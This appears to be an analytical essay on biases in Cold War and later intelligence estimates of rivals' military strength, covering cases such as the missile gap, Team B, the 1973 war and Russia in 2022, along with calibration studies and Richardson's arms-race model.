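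Counting does not help much either. The number of copies of a program means nothing, because anyone can make more at no cost. Analysts could count the computer science graduates in a rival's armed forces, but the skill of its best operators matters far more than how many it has. Politicians and journalists add to the confusion by using "cyber-attack" both for destroying a system and for stealing information from one. This makes espionage sound like the start of a war, and officials who are not specialists come to see it that way.

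Lin wrote that the gap between American defences and the threats they faced was growing, and that the most pessimistic view of rivals' intentions might be correct. He argues that analysts without hard information have little basis for challenging a worst-case assessment, so estimates become more alarming unless something counters that tendency. He advises policymakers who find the worst outcomes likely to spend more on recovering from an attack and on working without the damaged systems, which would also be useful against a weaker attacker.

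### The demand for one answer

Lin also observes that policymakers tend to regard an assessment with a wide range of uncertainty as useless, which gives analysts a reason to narrow it. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that judging analysts by their "batting average", the share of their predictions that come true, has the same effect, though many writers on intelligence recommend it. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, will stay in power for the year. If she simply predicts that he will stay, and earns one point for being right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she reports a 60 per cent chance that he will stay and a 40 per cent chance that he won't, and earns the share she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she does better by hiding her doubts.

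This scoring rewards analysts for predicting the most likely outcome and discourages them from studying unlikely disasters, so it does not itself push estimates upward. But according to Lin, many analysts also feel obliged to show policymakers the worst that could happen. A policymaker who insists on one answer may then receive only the top of the range, which saves him time but prevents him from choosing how much risk to accept.

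The layout of the 2002 Iraq estimate had a similar effect. Its summary opened with 42 paragraphs supporting the view that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. The main objection, that the evidence did not make a compelling case for an active nuclear programme, appeared in a two-paragraph box at the end.

### Soviet manpower in 1960

An argument over the size of the Soviet armed forces illustrates several of these habits. On 14 January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his forces had 3,623,000 men (Garthoff gives 3,624,000) and that he would cut them by a third. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) then in force, written in 1958, put the total at 4,325,000, about 700,000 higher.

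In *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960), written a week after the speech, some CIA officers recommended accepting his figure for Soviet troop strength as substantially correct. A newer National Intelligence Estimate, then almost finished, had lowered the American figure only to 4,265,000. The officers calculated that if the Soviet Union had some 600,000 fewer men than that, its military costs might be about 20 billion roubles lower than the American estimate. Overcounting soldiers had therefore also distorted the American view of the Soviet economy.

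Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a special estimate. The Army, Navy and Air Force each supplied manpower figures for their Soviet counterparts, and the combined total came out higher than before. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, and often they could not. The Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, and both had greatly overstated the number of men. The Army had a good idea of which Soviet units existed, but outside East Germany it had only weak evidence of how fully manned they were.

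That gap mattered because the divisions in East Germany, which Western intelligence could watch closely, were among the closest to full strength. The older estimates assumed that Soviet divisions averaged 70 per cent of full strength. The new estimate counted about 100 divisions at roughly two-thirds strength and 70 at one-third, an average of about 53 per cent.

In May 1960 all the services agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". The *Special National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department later published lists the parts of the new total, which add up to 3,625,000, only 2,000 more than he had announced. That is suspiciously close, since the estimate also states that the evidence could not establish the precise accuracy of any figure. The estimators assumed one sailor ashore for every sailor afloat, and they calculated the number of radar crews from the manning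 level they thought appropriate. These two entries, together with pilot training, naval training and coastal artillery, where the evidence was also thin, come to 420,000 men. The estimators knew the total they were trying to explain, which probably influenced their choices. The CIA's questions exposed weak claims, but Khrushchev's speech had prompted those questions and supplied the total.

Earlier American estimates also did not lean steadily upward. CIA analysis in 1956 and 1957 suggested that Soviet forces had grown from under 4 million in 1948 to almost 6 million by 1952–53. They were back to about 4 million by the late 1950s. American estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s, so they were about 1.5 million too low during the Korean War. Inertia explains this record better than self-interest does, because an alarming figure would have been most useful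 to the Army during that war.

### How well officials judge probabilities

Even officials with no reason to exaggerate may misjudge how much they know. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He surveyed them in nineteen sessions between 2015 and 2023, during courses at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each survey asked officials to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, so Friedman could score the answers immediately.

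He then compared the officials' stated probabilities with how often the statements were true.

| Probability that officials gave | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also calculated each official's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (lower is better). Answering 50 per cent to every question would score 0.250, and 68 per cent of the officials did worse. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of that knowledge.

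The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were given. Friedman asked one group a question and another group its opposite, for example whether the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State, or the reverse. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they came to 110 per cent. He suggests that it is easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, and that this contributes to the exaggeration of threats. In 2002, for example, American analysts considered whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets.

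Overconfidence makes the safety margin too small, because the margin should grow with uncertainty. If the true standard deviation is 30 but analysts believe it is 15, a planner who counts underestimates as nine times as costly as overestimates will choose 119 instead of 138. The rival will then exceed the plan about 26 per cent of the time instead of the 10 per cent the planner expected, and the average cost of error will be about 67 instead of 53. This readiness to believe, by contrast, pushes estimates up when the question is whether the rival has a secret programme. An agency can therefore be both too quick to believe in a hidden weapon and too sure about the size of the forces it can see. Reformers who remove the exaggeration without widening the ranges could leave the country with too little protection.

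These were quick answers to survey questions, and Friedman treats them as evidence of officials' intuitions, which a formal assessment might correct. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident. Friedman thinks working procedures may reduce individual overconfidence or even overcorrect it. His results therefore apply best to decisions officials make under time pressure.

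### Pressures toward low estimates

Several forces push estimates lower, and the most important is a fixed idea of what the rival will do. War on the Rocks cites two well-known cases as intelligence failures. In 1962, American analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, American and Israeli agencies judged that Arab armies would not attack, despite seeing military activity consistent with an attack. Both errors concerned the rival's actions more than its strength, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates of strength.

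Each exaggerated warning makes the next one less persuasive, and soldiers may later suffer as a result. Israel mobilised some of its forces in the spring of 1973, when war seemed close, but no attack came. Another mobilisation that autumn would have cost money and risked embarrassment, which made a reassuring explanation more attractive.

Finance ministries have a more direct interest in low estimates, because low estimates save money now and the armed forces bear the risk later. From 1919 the British government told its armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, had the ten years restart each day, and the government dropped the rule only in 1932. Soviet political leaders also wanted savings. CIA officers noted in 1960 that Khrushchev's troop cuts would release 1.2 million men for a civilian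 economy short of workers, and that Soviet military leaders had opposed his ideas.

Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that no reform can eliminate intelligence failures. In his view, the major ones come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts missing relevant data. Governments usually respond with remedies such as worst-case analysis, a devil's advocate, or new penalties and rewards for analysts. Betts held that these are impractical, because leaders have too little time, or create new problems while solving old ones. E-International Relations compares this to whack-a-mole, with new weaknesses appearing after each reform.

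The 1960 revision and Friedman's study suggest that some errors are easier to fix than this implies. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it, and their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. That is an improvement, although still worse than answering 50 per cent every time, and he did not test whether it lasted. But Betts argues persuasively that a government that punished analysts for every exaggerated threat would soon hear fewer warnings, including some it needed.

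### Prudence or self-interest

A high estimate does not prove self-interest. An honest analyst with no budget to defend would also prefer 138 to 100 if they believed that a shortfall was nine times as bad as an excess. Many of the American intelligence officers who leaned toward the worst plausible case were probably being prudent in this way.

Prudence does leave different evidence from self-interest, though. A prudent analyst can say that the most likely figure is 100 and that the other 38 is a margin. In 1960 the services presented the extra Soviet troops as real men, so they could not point to a margin when the CIA asked for evidence. A prudent margin should also shrink as the evidence improves, so an office that keeps the same margin after better photographs arrive needs to explain why.

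The Air Force expected far more Soviet missiles than the Navy did. Prudence alone cannot explain the difference, because a shortage of American missiles would have been equally bad for the country whichever service had written the forecast. The two services must have held different beliefs or had different interests. A planner who sees such a gap should ask both offices for their evidence before setting his own margin.

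## How Cold War and later estimates compared with the facts

If analysts and armed services mostly gain by guessing high, most of their estimates should have been too high. The Cold War allows a check, because American agencies forecast the numbers of specific Soviet weapons for specific dates, and analysts could later count many of those weapons in satellite photographs. The figures in the table come from Garthoff.

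| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (made in 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by mid-1961 (made in December 1957) | 4 | Too high |
| Medium-range missile launchers | 250 from mid-1961 (made in 1960) | 709 | Too low |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 (made in 1954–57) | More than twice as many by 1960 | Too low |
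| Intercontinental missiles | 400–700 by mid-1970 (made in October 1964) | 1,371 | Too low |

The early forecasts fit the pattern of mirror-imaging, since they were too high for weapons that could reach the United States and too low for those that mainly threatened its allies. Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* reports that, for 1963, the underestimate of medium-range launchers roughly offset the overestimate of intercontinental ones. American planners therefore expected about the right number of Soviet missiles but the wrong kinds. A government in Bonn or Paris that relied on the same estimates would have prepared for too few missiles, while Washington prepared for too many.

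### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s the CIA had little information on Soviet aircraft production, and it accepted Air Force projections of 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The forecast caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* describes a widespread belief that the Soviet Union could disarm the United States in a first strike unless American factories built B-52 bombers faster. U-2 spy planes then began photographing Soviet aircraft plants, and by 1958 CIA analysts' detailed study of the plants had discredited the claim of a bomber gap.

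By then a larger scare had begun. From 1954 to March 1957 the NIEs expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. But in 1957, as Wohlstetter recounts, officials found in secret that they had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could test such a missile. The first test came that August, and in October a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The agencies had been wrong about the test and nearly right about deployment, yet they now moved the deployment date forward to 1958 or 1959. In December they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. (The Strategy Bridge gives 1,000 for mid-1961, but Garthoff cites the estimate itself.)

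The agencies disagreed because the evidence could be explained in more than one way. Soviet engineers stopped testing the missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took the pause to mean that the missile worked and was already being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the engineers had run into problems. The missile was too bulky to be practical, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one.

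Nobody knew how many missiles Soviet factories could make. The Strategy Bridge cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that analysts often settled such questions by looking at American industry. They expected Soviet factories to make as many as 500 missiles a year, although neither the evidence nor past experience justified the figure.

The forecasts varied widely because there was so little to constrain them. In June 1961 the NIE still allowed for up to 400 missiles by mid-1964. Army and Navy intelligence expected far fewer. The Air Force, whose interests and beliefs both favoured a high figure, expected up to 1,450 by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached only in 1971.

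Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap in 1961. U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in the gap could suppose that the missiles were in areas the planes had missed. Satellites photographed the rest of the country and found only a handful of SS-6s. Analysts then reinterpreted the pause in missile testing with more confidence, and in September the intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate.

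McNamara had reached a similar view earlier in the year. In *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that the Air Force estimate had leaked to Congress and become a major issue in the 1960 election. His first task as Secretary of Defense was to find out the size of the gap. After three or four weeks he concluded that there was a gap but that it favoured the United States, which had about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300 or so. He told reporters this, believing he was off the record, and that afternoon's headline was that there was no missile gap. He also recalled that the Air Force had acted in good faith and that his view matched the CIA's. His view can have matched the CIA's only on the balance in 1961, since the CIA still forecast a large Soviet build-up in the NIE it drafted that June.

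The columnist Joseph Alsop, who coined the phrase "missile gap", still thought in 1974 that President Eisenhower should have prepared for one. In his reply to Wohlstetter he estimated that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and he compared doing little about it to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. The share of analysts who fear something is not the probability that it will happen, and a Soviet lead in missiles would not have made an attack certain. But Alsop is right that a risk can be worth preparing for even if the forecast proves wrong. American strategic forces were then concentrated at only about 50 targets, and dispersing them would have been a sensible hedge even if the probability of a gap was well below 30 per cent.

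### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Wohlstetter thought that the belief in constant American exaggeration had grown out of one famous case, the missile gap. He tested the belief in three steps:

1. He searched the Secretary of Defense's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972, including figures that the Pentagon had only recently declassified, for every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers.
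2. He discarded short-term predictions that merely expected the Soviet Union to finish launchers it had already started.
3. He compared the 51 predictions that remained with the number of weapons the Soviet Union had on the predicted date, up to mid-1972.

He preferred these reports to the NIEs because the Secretary gave precise numbers and used them to justify American programmes. The Secretary had also said that the top of his range exceeded the highest figure in the NIEs, so using his reports should have favoured the theory of exaggeration.

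Each prediction gave a range. In February 1962, for example, the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have 350 to 650 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1967. By Wohlstetter's count it had about 570, in the upper half of that range.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Middle of range as a share of the outcome, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
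| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

The outcome was above the middle of the estimated range in 49 of 51 cases, and above the top in 42. For bombers, the main mistake was repeatedly expecting the Soviet Union to retire old aircraft that it kept.

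These averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles in each prediction already existed or were under construction when the Secretary made it. Wohlstetter therefore also looked only at the increase beyond those missiles. The middle of the predicted range was about a third of the actual increase in intercontinental missiles and just under half of the actual increase in submarine-launched ones. The forecasts did not improve as information accumulated.

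He blamed an American idea that officials had projected onto Moscow. Many strategists thought that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, since they could destroy the enemy's largest cities. The Soviet Union had about that many in 1964 and 1965, and McNamara said publicly in 1965 that nothing indicated that it wanted a force as large as the American one. Between October 1966 and October 1967, the Soviet force grew from 340 launchers to 720.

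Garthoff's figures from the NIEs, which Wohlstetter did not use, show the same error. In 1964 even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, expected the Soviet Union to have only 600 to 900 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for a modest deterrent, although the United States had chosen to build more than 1,000 missiles for its own.

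In a reply printed with Wohlstetter's second article, the arms control specialists Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that he had counted only launchers and aircraft. The strength of a missile force also depends on its accuracy and on how many warheads each missile carries, and the Pentagon had exaggerated both. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that the Soviet Union could have missiles with several separately targeted warheads by mid-1971, but it was still testing them in 1974. McNamara had planned on Soviet missile defences around major cities by the early 1970s, but only Moscow got them. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, added that American analysts had at one time expected about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The Soviet Union had built fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

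Halperin and Stone also pointed out that the Pentagon had declassified its launcher numbers but not the rest of its assessments, so outsiders could not check the whole record. They denied that serious analysts had ever claimed the United States "invariably" overestimated, which is the version of the claim that Wohlstetter refuted.

The period he studied also excludes the largest overestimates, because it starts just after the missile gap. The 51 predictions are not independent tests, because a Secretary who misjudged the Soviet build-up once would repeat the mistake in several predictions for different years. The result is best read as strong evidence of one long underestimate of numbers, which lasted most of a decade. This disproves the claim that estimates are always too high, but it does not show that they are usually too low.

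### Team B and the window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s the underestimates had made many officials suspicious of the CIA. Several members of a board that advised the President on intelligence thought the 1974 and 1975 NIEs were too complacent. They asked for a panel of outside experts, more sceptical of Soviet aims, to write a competing estimate from the same secret data. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. The panel, known as Team B, worked in the summer and autumn of 1976 under the historian Richard Pipes.

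Team B concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was offering concessions on disarmament. The panel's narrower claims can also be checked:

- It expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235, and it credited the aircraft with too long a range.
- It expected a mobile missile defence system, which the Soviet Union never fielded.
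- It denied that the needs of the civilian economy were restraining the Soviet build-up, when Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending.
- It treated the lack of any intelligence on a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous. No such threat appeared.

The last item has the same fault as the Air Force's reading of the pause in missile tests. It counts missing evidence as a sign of danger, so no observation can lower the estimate.

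The most consequential dispute was over missile accuracy. Analysts measure it by the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American estimates with Soviet documents held in a California archive. In 1974 the American agencies agreed that the first Soviet missiles with several separately targeted warheads had an accuracy no better than about 470 metres. After Team B challenged this, the National Intelligence Estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres, so the revision moved the estimate further from the truth.

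The larger error followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of these missiles. American analysts apparently mistook them for the next generation, which they had not expected until the early or middle 1980s, and estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, estimated it at 350 to 400 metres.

A simple calculation shows why the difference mattered. Suppose a warhead destroys an underground missile silo if it lands within 300 metres. If misses scatter evenly in all directions along a bell curve, its chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^((300/c)²), where c is the accuracy in metres. With an accuracy of 250 metres the chance is about 63 per cent, and two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 136 intact. With an accuracy of 375 metres the chance is about 36 per cent, and about 412 would survive.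 The 300-metre figure is invented and the calculation assumes that every missile works, but it shows how a modest error in estimating accuracy can triple the predicted number of survivors.

American intelligence agencies reported in 1981 that a Soviet attack using two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of America's Minuteman missile silos, and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. People who feared Soviet intentions called the years before new American missiles arrived a "window of vulnerability", in which Moscow could attack or, more plausibly, use the threat of attack to make gains elsewhere. According to Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviet Union barely reached the reported capability in 1991.

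American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which made the comparison look worse for the United States. In 1978 they projected that a similar attack in 1988 would leave about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silo-based missiles but no more than about 17 of 1,000 American ones. About 40 per cent of Soviet silos were still weakly protected in 1979.

Podvig and Garthoff differ on how much Team B was to blame. Podvig thinks its conclusions influenced the later NIEs on Soviet intentions. Garthoff finds that Team B had little direct effect on the estimates and attributes the new accuracy figures to the missile tests, which had gone better than the agencies expected. Garthoff's dates support him on the largest error, since the agencies adopted the figures of 220 to 280 metres only after the tests. But Team B had already given the public an alarming story that those figures then seemed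 to confirm.

Even if the mistaken figures had been correct, the window would have been hard to exploit. The intelligence agencies consistently judged in the NIEs that the American deterrent as a whole was safe, because submarines and bombers would survive an attack on the silos. Fear of the window still helped win support for the MX and Trident II missiles. The agencies reassessed Soviet accuracy in 1983 and soon afterwards estimated that the Minuteman force would not become vulnerable until the early 1990s, close to Podvig's date.

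Soviet leaders' aims are less certain than their missiles' capabilities. Podvig argues that the decision to protect silos and the testimony of retired officers point to a strategy of retaliation. The Strategy Bridge quotes a Soviet nuclear planner, Andrian Danilevich, who said that the Kremlin "strove to achieve superiority". Both may be right, because a government can want more missiles than its rival without believing that it could disarm the rival in a single strike.

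### Israel before October 1973

Israel's military intelligence service counted Egyptian and Syrian weapons fairly well in 1973, but it misjudged what the two armies could do with them. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and suppress its air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions "the Conception". Egypt still lacked enough of those weapons, so the service's head, Eli Zeira, judged war unlikely even as both armies massed at the front.

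The Conception described what Egypt would need to win the kind of war Israel fought, with control of the air. President Anwar Sadat had settled on a smaller aim that did not require the bombers. He meant to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles, and so force negotiations over the rest of Sinai.

Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October. Israel's leaders had received firm warning only early that morning, so the reserves that made up most of the army had barely begun to mobilise. Fewer than 500 soldiers held the forts along the canal, and on the Golan Heights about 180 Israeli tanks faced some 1,400 Syrian ones. Egyptian infantry with portable anti-tank missiles defeated an Israeli armoured counter-attack on 8 October, and anti-aircraft missiles shot down many of the Israeli planes sent to help.

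Israel recovered and ended the war with its troops west of the canal, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers had died, out of a population of just over three million. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, called for Zeira's removal, and Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned in April 1974. Military spending rose to more than a quarter of national output in the mid-1970s. A full mobilisation a few days earlier would have cost little by comparison, so it would have been justified even without a high chance of war.

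### Russia's army before February 2022

American intelligence agencies correctly warned in late 2021 and early 2022 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but overestimated how well its army would fight. In early February, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, privately told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. Russia had massed more than 150,000 troops and had far more aircraft, tanks and missiles than Ukraine. Its quick seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its air campaign in Syria had also persuaded many Western analysts that a decade of military reform had worked.

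The invasion began on 24 February. Russian columns north of Kyiv ran short of fuel and food, and the air force failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences. By early April Russia had withdrawn from the whole Kyiv region. Analysts had found it easier to count equipment than to judge supply, training and command. They had also doubted Ukraine's will to fight, as Scott Berrier, the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, admitted to senators in March.

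The overestimate of Russia's strength also harmed Ukraine. Western governments expected a short war followed by an insurgency, so they had sent mainly light weapons, such as shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles. They had little reason to send artillery to a country they expected to collapse within days. The United States announced its first shipment of howitzers in mid-April, seven weeks into the war. Nobody can say how much difference earlier deliveries would have made. Some officials had also held back for fear of provoking Russia, and Ukrainian crews would have needed time to train.

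Russia's leaders also overrated their own army and underrated Ukraine's, with much worse consequences, because they started a war on that basis. Such an estimate always compares two forces, so one mistake can lead outsiders to do too little for the weaker side and lead the stronger side to attack it.

### How one error led to the next

Wohlstetter observed that when an error becomes public, "the spectacle encourages a swing to the opposite extreme". Sputnik exposed an underestimate, and the overestimate known as the missile gap followed. After the gap became an embarrassment, a decade of low forecasts began. Garthoff traces the alarm of the 1970s partly to those low forecasts. In 1974 Wohlstetter warned against swinging from understatement to exaggeration, and Team B began work two years later.

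From 1970 to 1977, the actual number of Soviet warheads fell within the range that the agencies had projected. In every year from 1978 to 1985, it fell below the bottom of the range. Those forecasts were too high, whereas Wohlstetter had found that forecasts of launchers were too low.

Overcorrection cannot explain why the agencies overestimated heavy bombers in the 1950s while underestimating medium ones. Halperin and Stone explained part of the record differently. In their view, Americans were slow to believe that Soviet scientists could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume that factories could mass-produce it, and finally surprised at how long production went on. Errors would then alternate as each weapon matured, even if nobody was overcorrecting. This account fits the history of intercontinental missiles up to 1970 as well as Wohlstetter's does.

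The later cases suggest overcorrection, because estimates swung without any new weapon to explain the change. In November 1977 Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that Sadat's offer to come to Jerusalem to talk about peace might be another deception like that of 1973. Sadat arrived a few days later, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. After Russia's failure at Kyiv, many Western officials hoped that Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 would break through the Russian lines, but it gained little ground. In April 2024 General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, told Congress that Russia's army was 15 per cent larger than it had been at the start of the invasion.

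In most of these cases, analysts or officials responded to a mistake by changing their best guess but remained about as sure of it as before. A mistake is better evidence of how wide the range of estimates should be than of the direction of the next mistake. An agency that has just guessed far too low should raise its estimate if the new evidence supports a higher one, but it should also lower the bottom of its range.

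## How overestimates can drive an arms spiral

The calculations so far have allowed for errors in estimating the rival's strength but assumed that planners' decisions do not affect it. Garthoff thinks American estimators made the same assumption partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. A government that plans to attack builds the forces it needs whatever its rival does, but one that fears attack considers its rival's forces when deciding what to build.

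American estimators occasionally allowed for a rival's reactions, with poor results. The 1966 National Intelligence Estimate assumed that Soviet leaders would limit their missile force partly to avoid provoking the United States into outbuilding it. It forecast 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, when the Soviet Union actually had 1,601. Knowing that a rival will react is of little use to a planner who doesn't know how strongly or in which direction.

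### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of an arms spiral comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who worked on it between the two world wars. Let x and y be the military budgets of two rival states. Richardson wrote the speed at which each budget changes as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = lx − by + f

The terms ky and lx are each side's reaction to the other's budget. The terms ax and by are the drag of expense, which grows with a side's own budget. The constants g and f stand for grievances and ambitions, which would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. If ab is greater than kl, the drag outweighs the reactions and both budgets settle. If ab is smaller than kl, and both sides have some grievance, the budgets grow without limit.

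Richardson fitted his equations to the budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913, and found a close match. But five years is a weak test, because many other formulas would also fit a short, smooth rise.

A simpler version shows what overestimates do. A side's budget, x, stops changing when dx/dt = 0, or x = g/a + (k/a)y, where y is the rival's budget. Suppose g/a is 40 and k/a is 0.6, so each side wants a budget of 40 plus 0.6 times its rival's. Two equal sides then settle at 40/(1 − 0.6), or 100 each.

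Suppose each side, to be safe, multiplies its count of the rival's force by a padding factor h. Each then wants a force of 40 plus 0.6h times the rival's true force, and both forces settle at 40/(1 − 0.6h).

| Padding factor h | Force a planner expects to need, if the rival stays at 100 | Force each side ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 106 | 118 |
| 1.3 | 118 | 182 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 400 |
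| 1.6 | 136 | 1,000 |
| 1.7 | 142 | No limit |

The limit disappears once h reaches 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because each extra unit on one side then leads the other to add at least one.

A planner who pads his estimate of the rival's force by 30 per cent expects to buy 18 extra units, but ends up buying 82 because he has not allowed for the rival's reaction to his extra units or for padding by the rival's planners. If he alone padded, he would settle at about 134 and the rival at about 120. With both padding, each side's force rises from 100 to 118, then to 132, 143 and 152, approaching 182, where the two sides are as evenly matched as they were at 100.

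The rival's growth also hides the original mistake. The padded estimate was 130 units when the rival had 100, but two rounds later the rival has 132. An analyst who checks old forecasts against later facts, as the previous section did, could conclude that the estimate was early rather than wrong.

Even a margin that the percentile rule recommends can have this effect. If uncertainty grows in proportion to the rival's force, the plan of 138 for a cost ratio of 9 to 1 is a padding factor of 1.38. If both sides follow that rule, they settle at about 233. The plan of 215, in which three offices each added a margin, has a factor of 2.15, and the model has no resting point at that factor.

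These results depend on the 0.6, which is invented. If each side instead wanted a base of 70 plus 0.3 times the rival's force, they would still settle at 100 without padding, but at only about 115 with padding of 30 per cent. The model shows that a spiral is possible, but whether one happened depends on how strongly the two governments reacted to each other.

### From a building site in Estonia to more warheads

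By 1964 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a defence against ballistic missiles. In 1960 a U-2 had photographed two large radars at a test range near Lake Balkhash, and signals from a Soviet nuclear test the next year confirmed that the radars could track missiles. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* traces what followed through declassified intelligence reports.

In July 1964 a satellite photographed two launch sites with an unfamiliar layout, one just outside Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and one near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six missiles each but contained no missiles or radars. Neither town was an obvious place to defend, but both lay on the route that American bombers and missiles would take to the main Soviet cities, which suggested a barrier protecting a wide area. That December's National Intelligence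 Estimate found "persuasive reasons" to connect the sites with missile defence, but called any judgement premature.

A few weeks earlier, in November 1964, the Pentagon had decided to develop multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Decoys might not fool a Soviet radar, but a defence with fewer interceptors than incoming warheads was bound to let some through. If 100 interceptors guarded Moscow, at least 50 of 150 incoming warheads would get past them. Putting several warheads on each missile was the affordable way to outnumber the interceptors.

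The agencies argued about the Tallinn system for the next three years. In 1965 the CIA doubted that the system's radars could guide an interceptor to a warhead, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army and the Air Force thought the system was mainly for missile defence. According to Garthoff, some American estimators could not see why anyone would build a high-altitude missile against American bombers, given how the United States planned to use them, so they inferred that the system had another purpose. But Soviet planners also had to consider other countries' air forces.

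In February 1966 the CIA found a photograph that seemed to show the missile with three boosters and no wings, which suggested that it was fast enough to hit an incoming warhead. In August 1967 the agency announced that a shadow had misled its analysts. The missile had wings, which are useful only inside the atmosphere, and none of the sites had facilities for the nuclear warheads that an interceptor would probably need. The CIA and the Navy now considered the system a defence against aircraft. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought a missile defence role was unlikely but could not rule it out, and the Air Force still believed the system had that role.

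Sayre Stevens criticised this kind of reasoning in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, an article for the CIA's journal. An analyst had designed an imaginary Soviet interceptor system to fit the observed radar and signals, and had shown mathematically that it would work. Such a calculation can establish that the Soviet Union could have built the system, but is no evidence that it did.

The Tallinn system was so widespread that even a slight ability to hit warheads would have mattered. The Soviet Union deployed it at more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 in all, but built only 64 launchers for its real missile defence, around Moscow. The CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* forecast Soviet missile defences around major urban and industrial areas, possibly 20 to 30 of them by 1975. Later NIEs allowed for up to 7,000 launchers.

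Replying to Wohlstetter in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Halperin and Stone described the prospect of such defences as at least the rationale for McNamara's approval of MIRVs. The United States deployed its first land-based MIRV missile in 1970 and its first submarine-based one in 1971.

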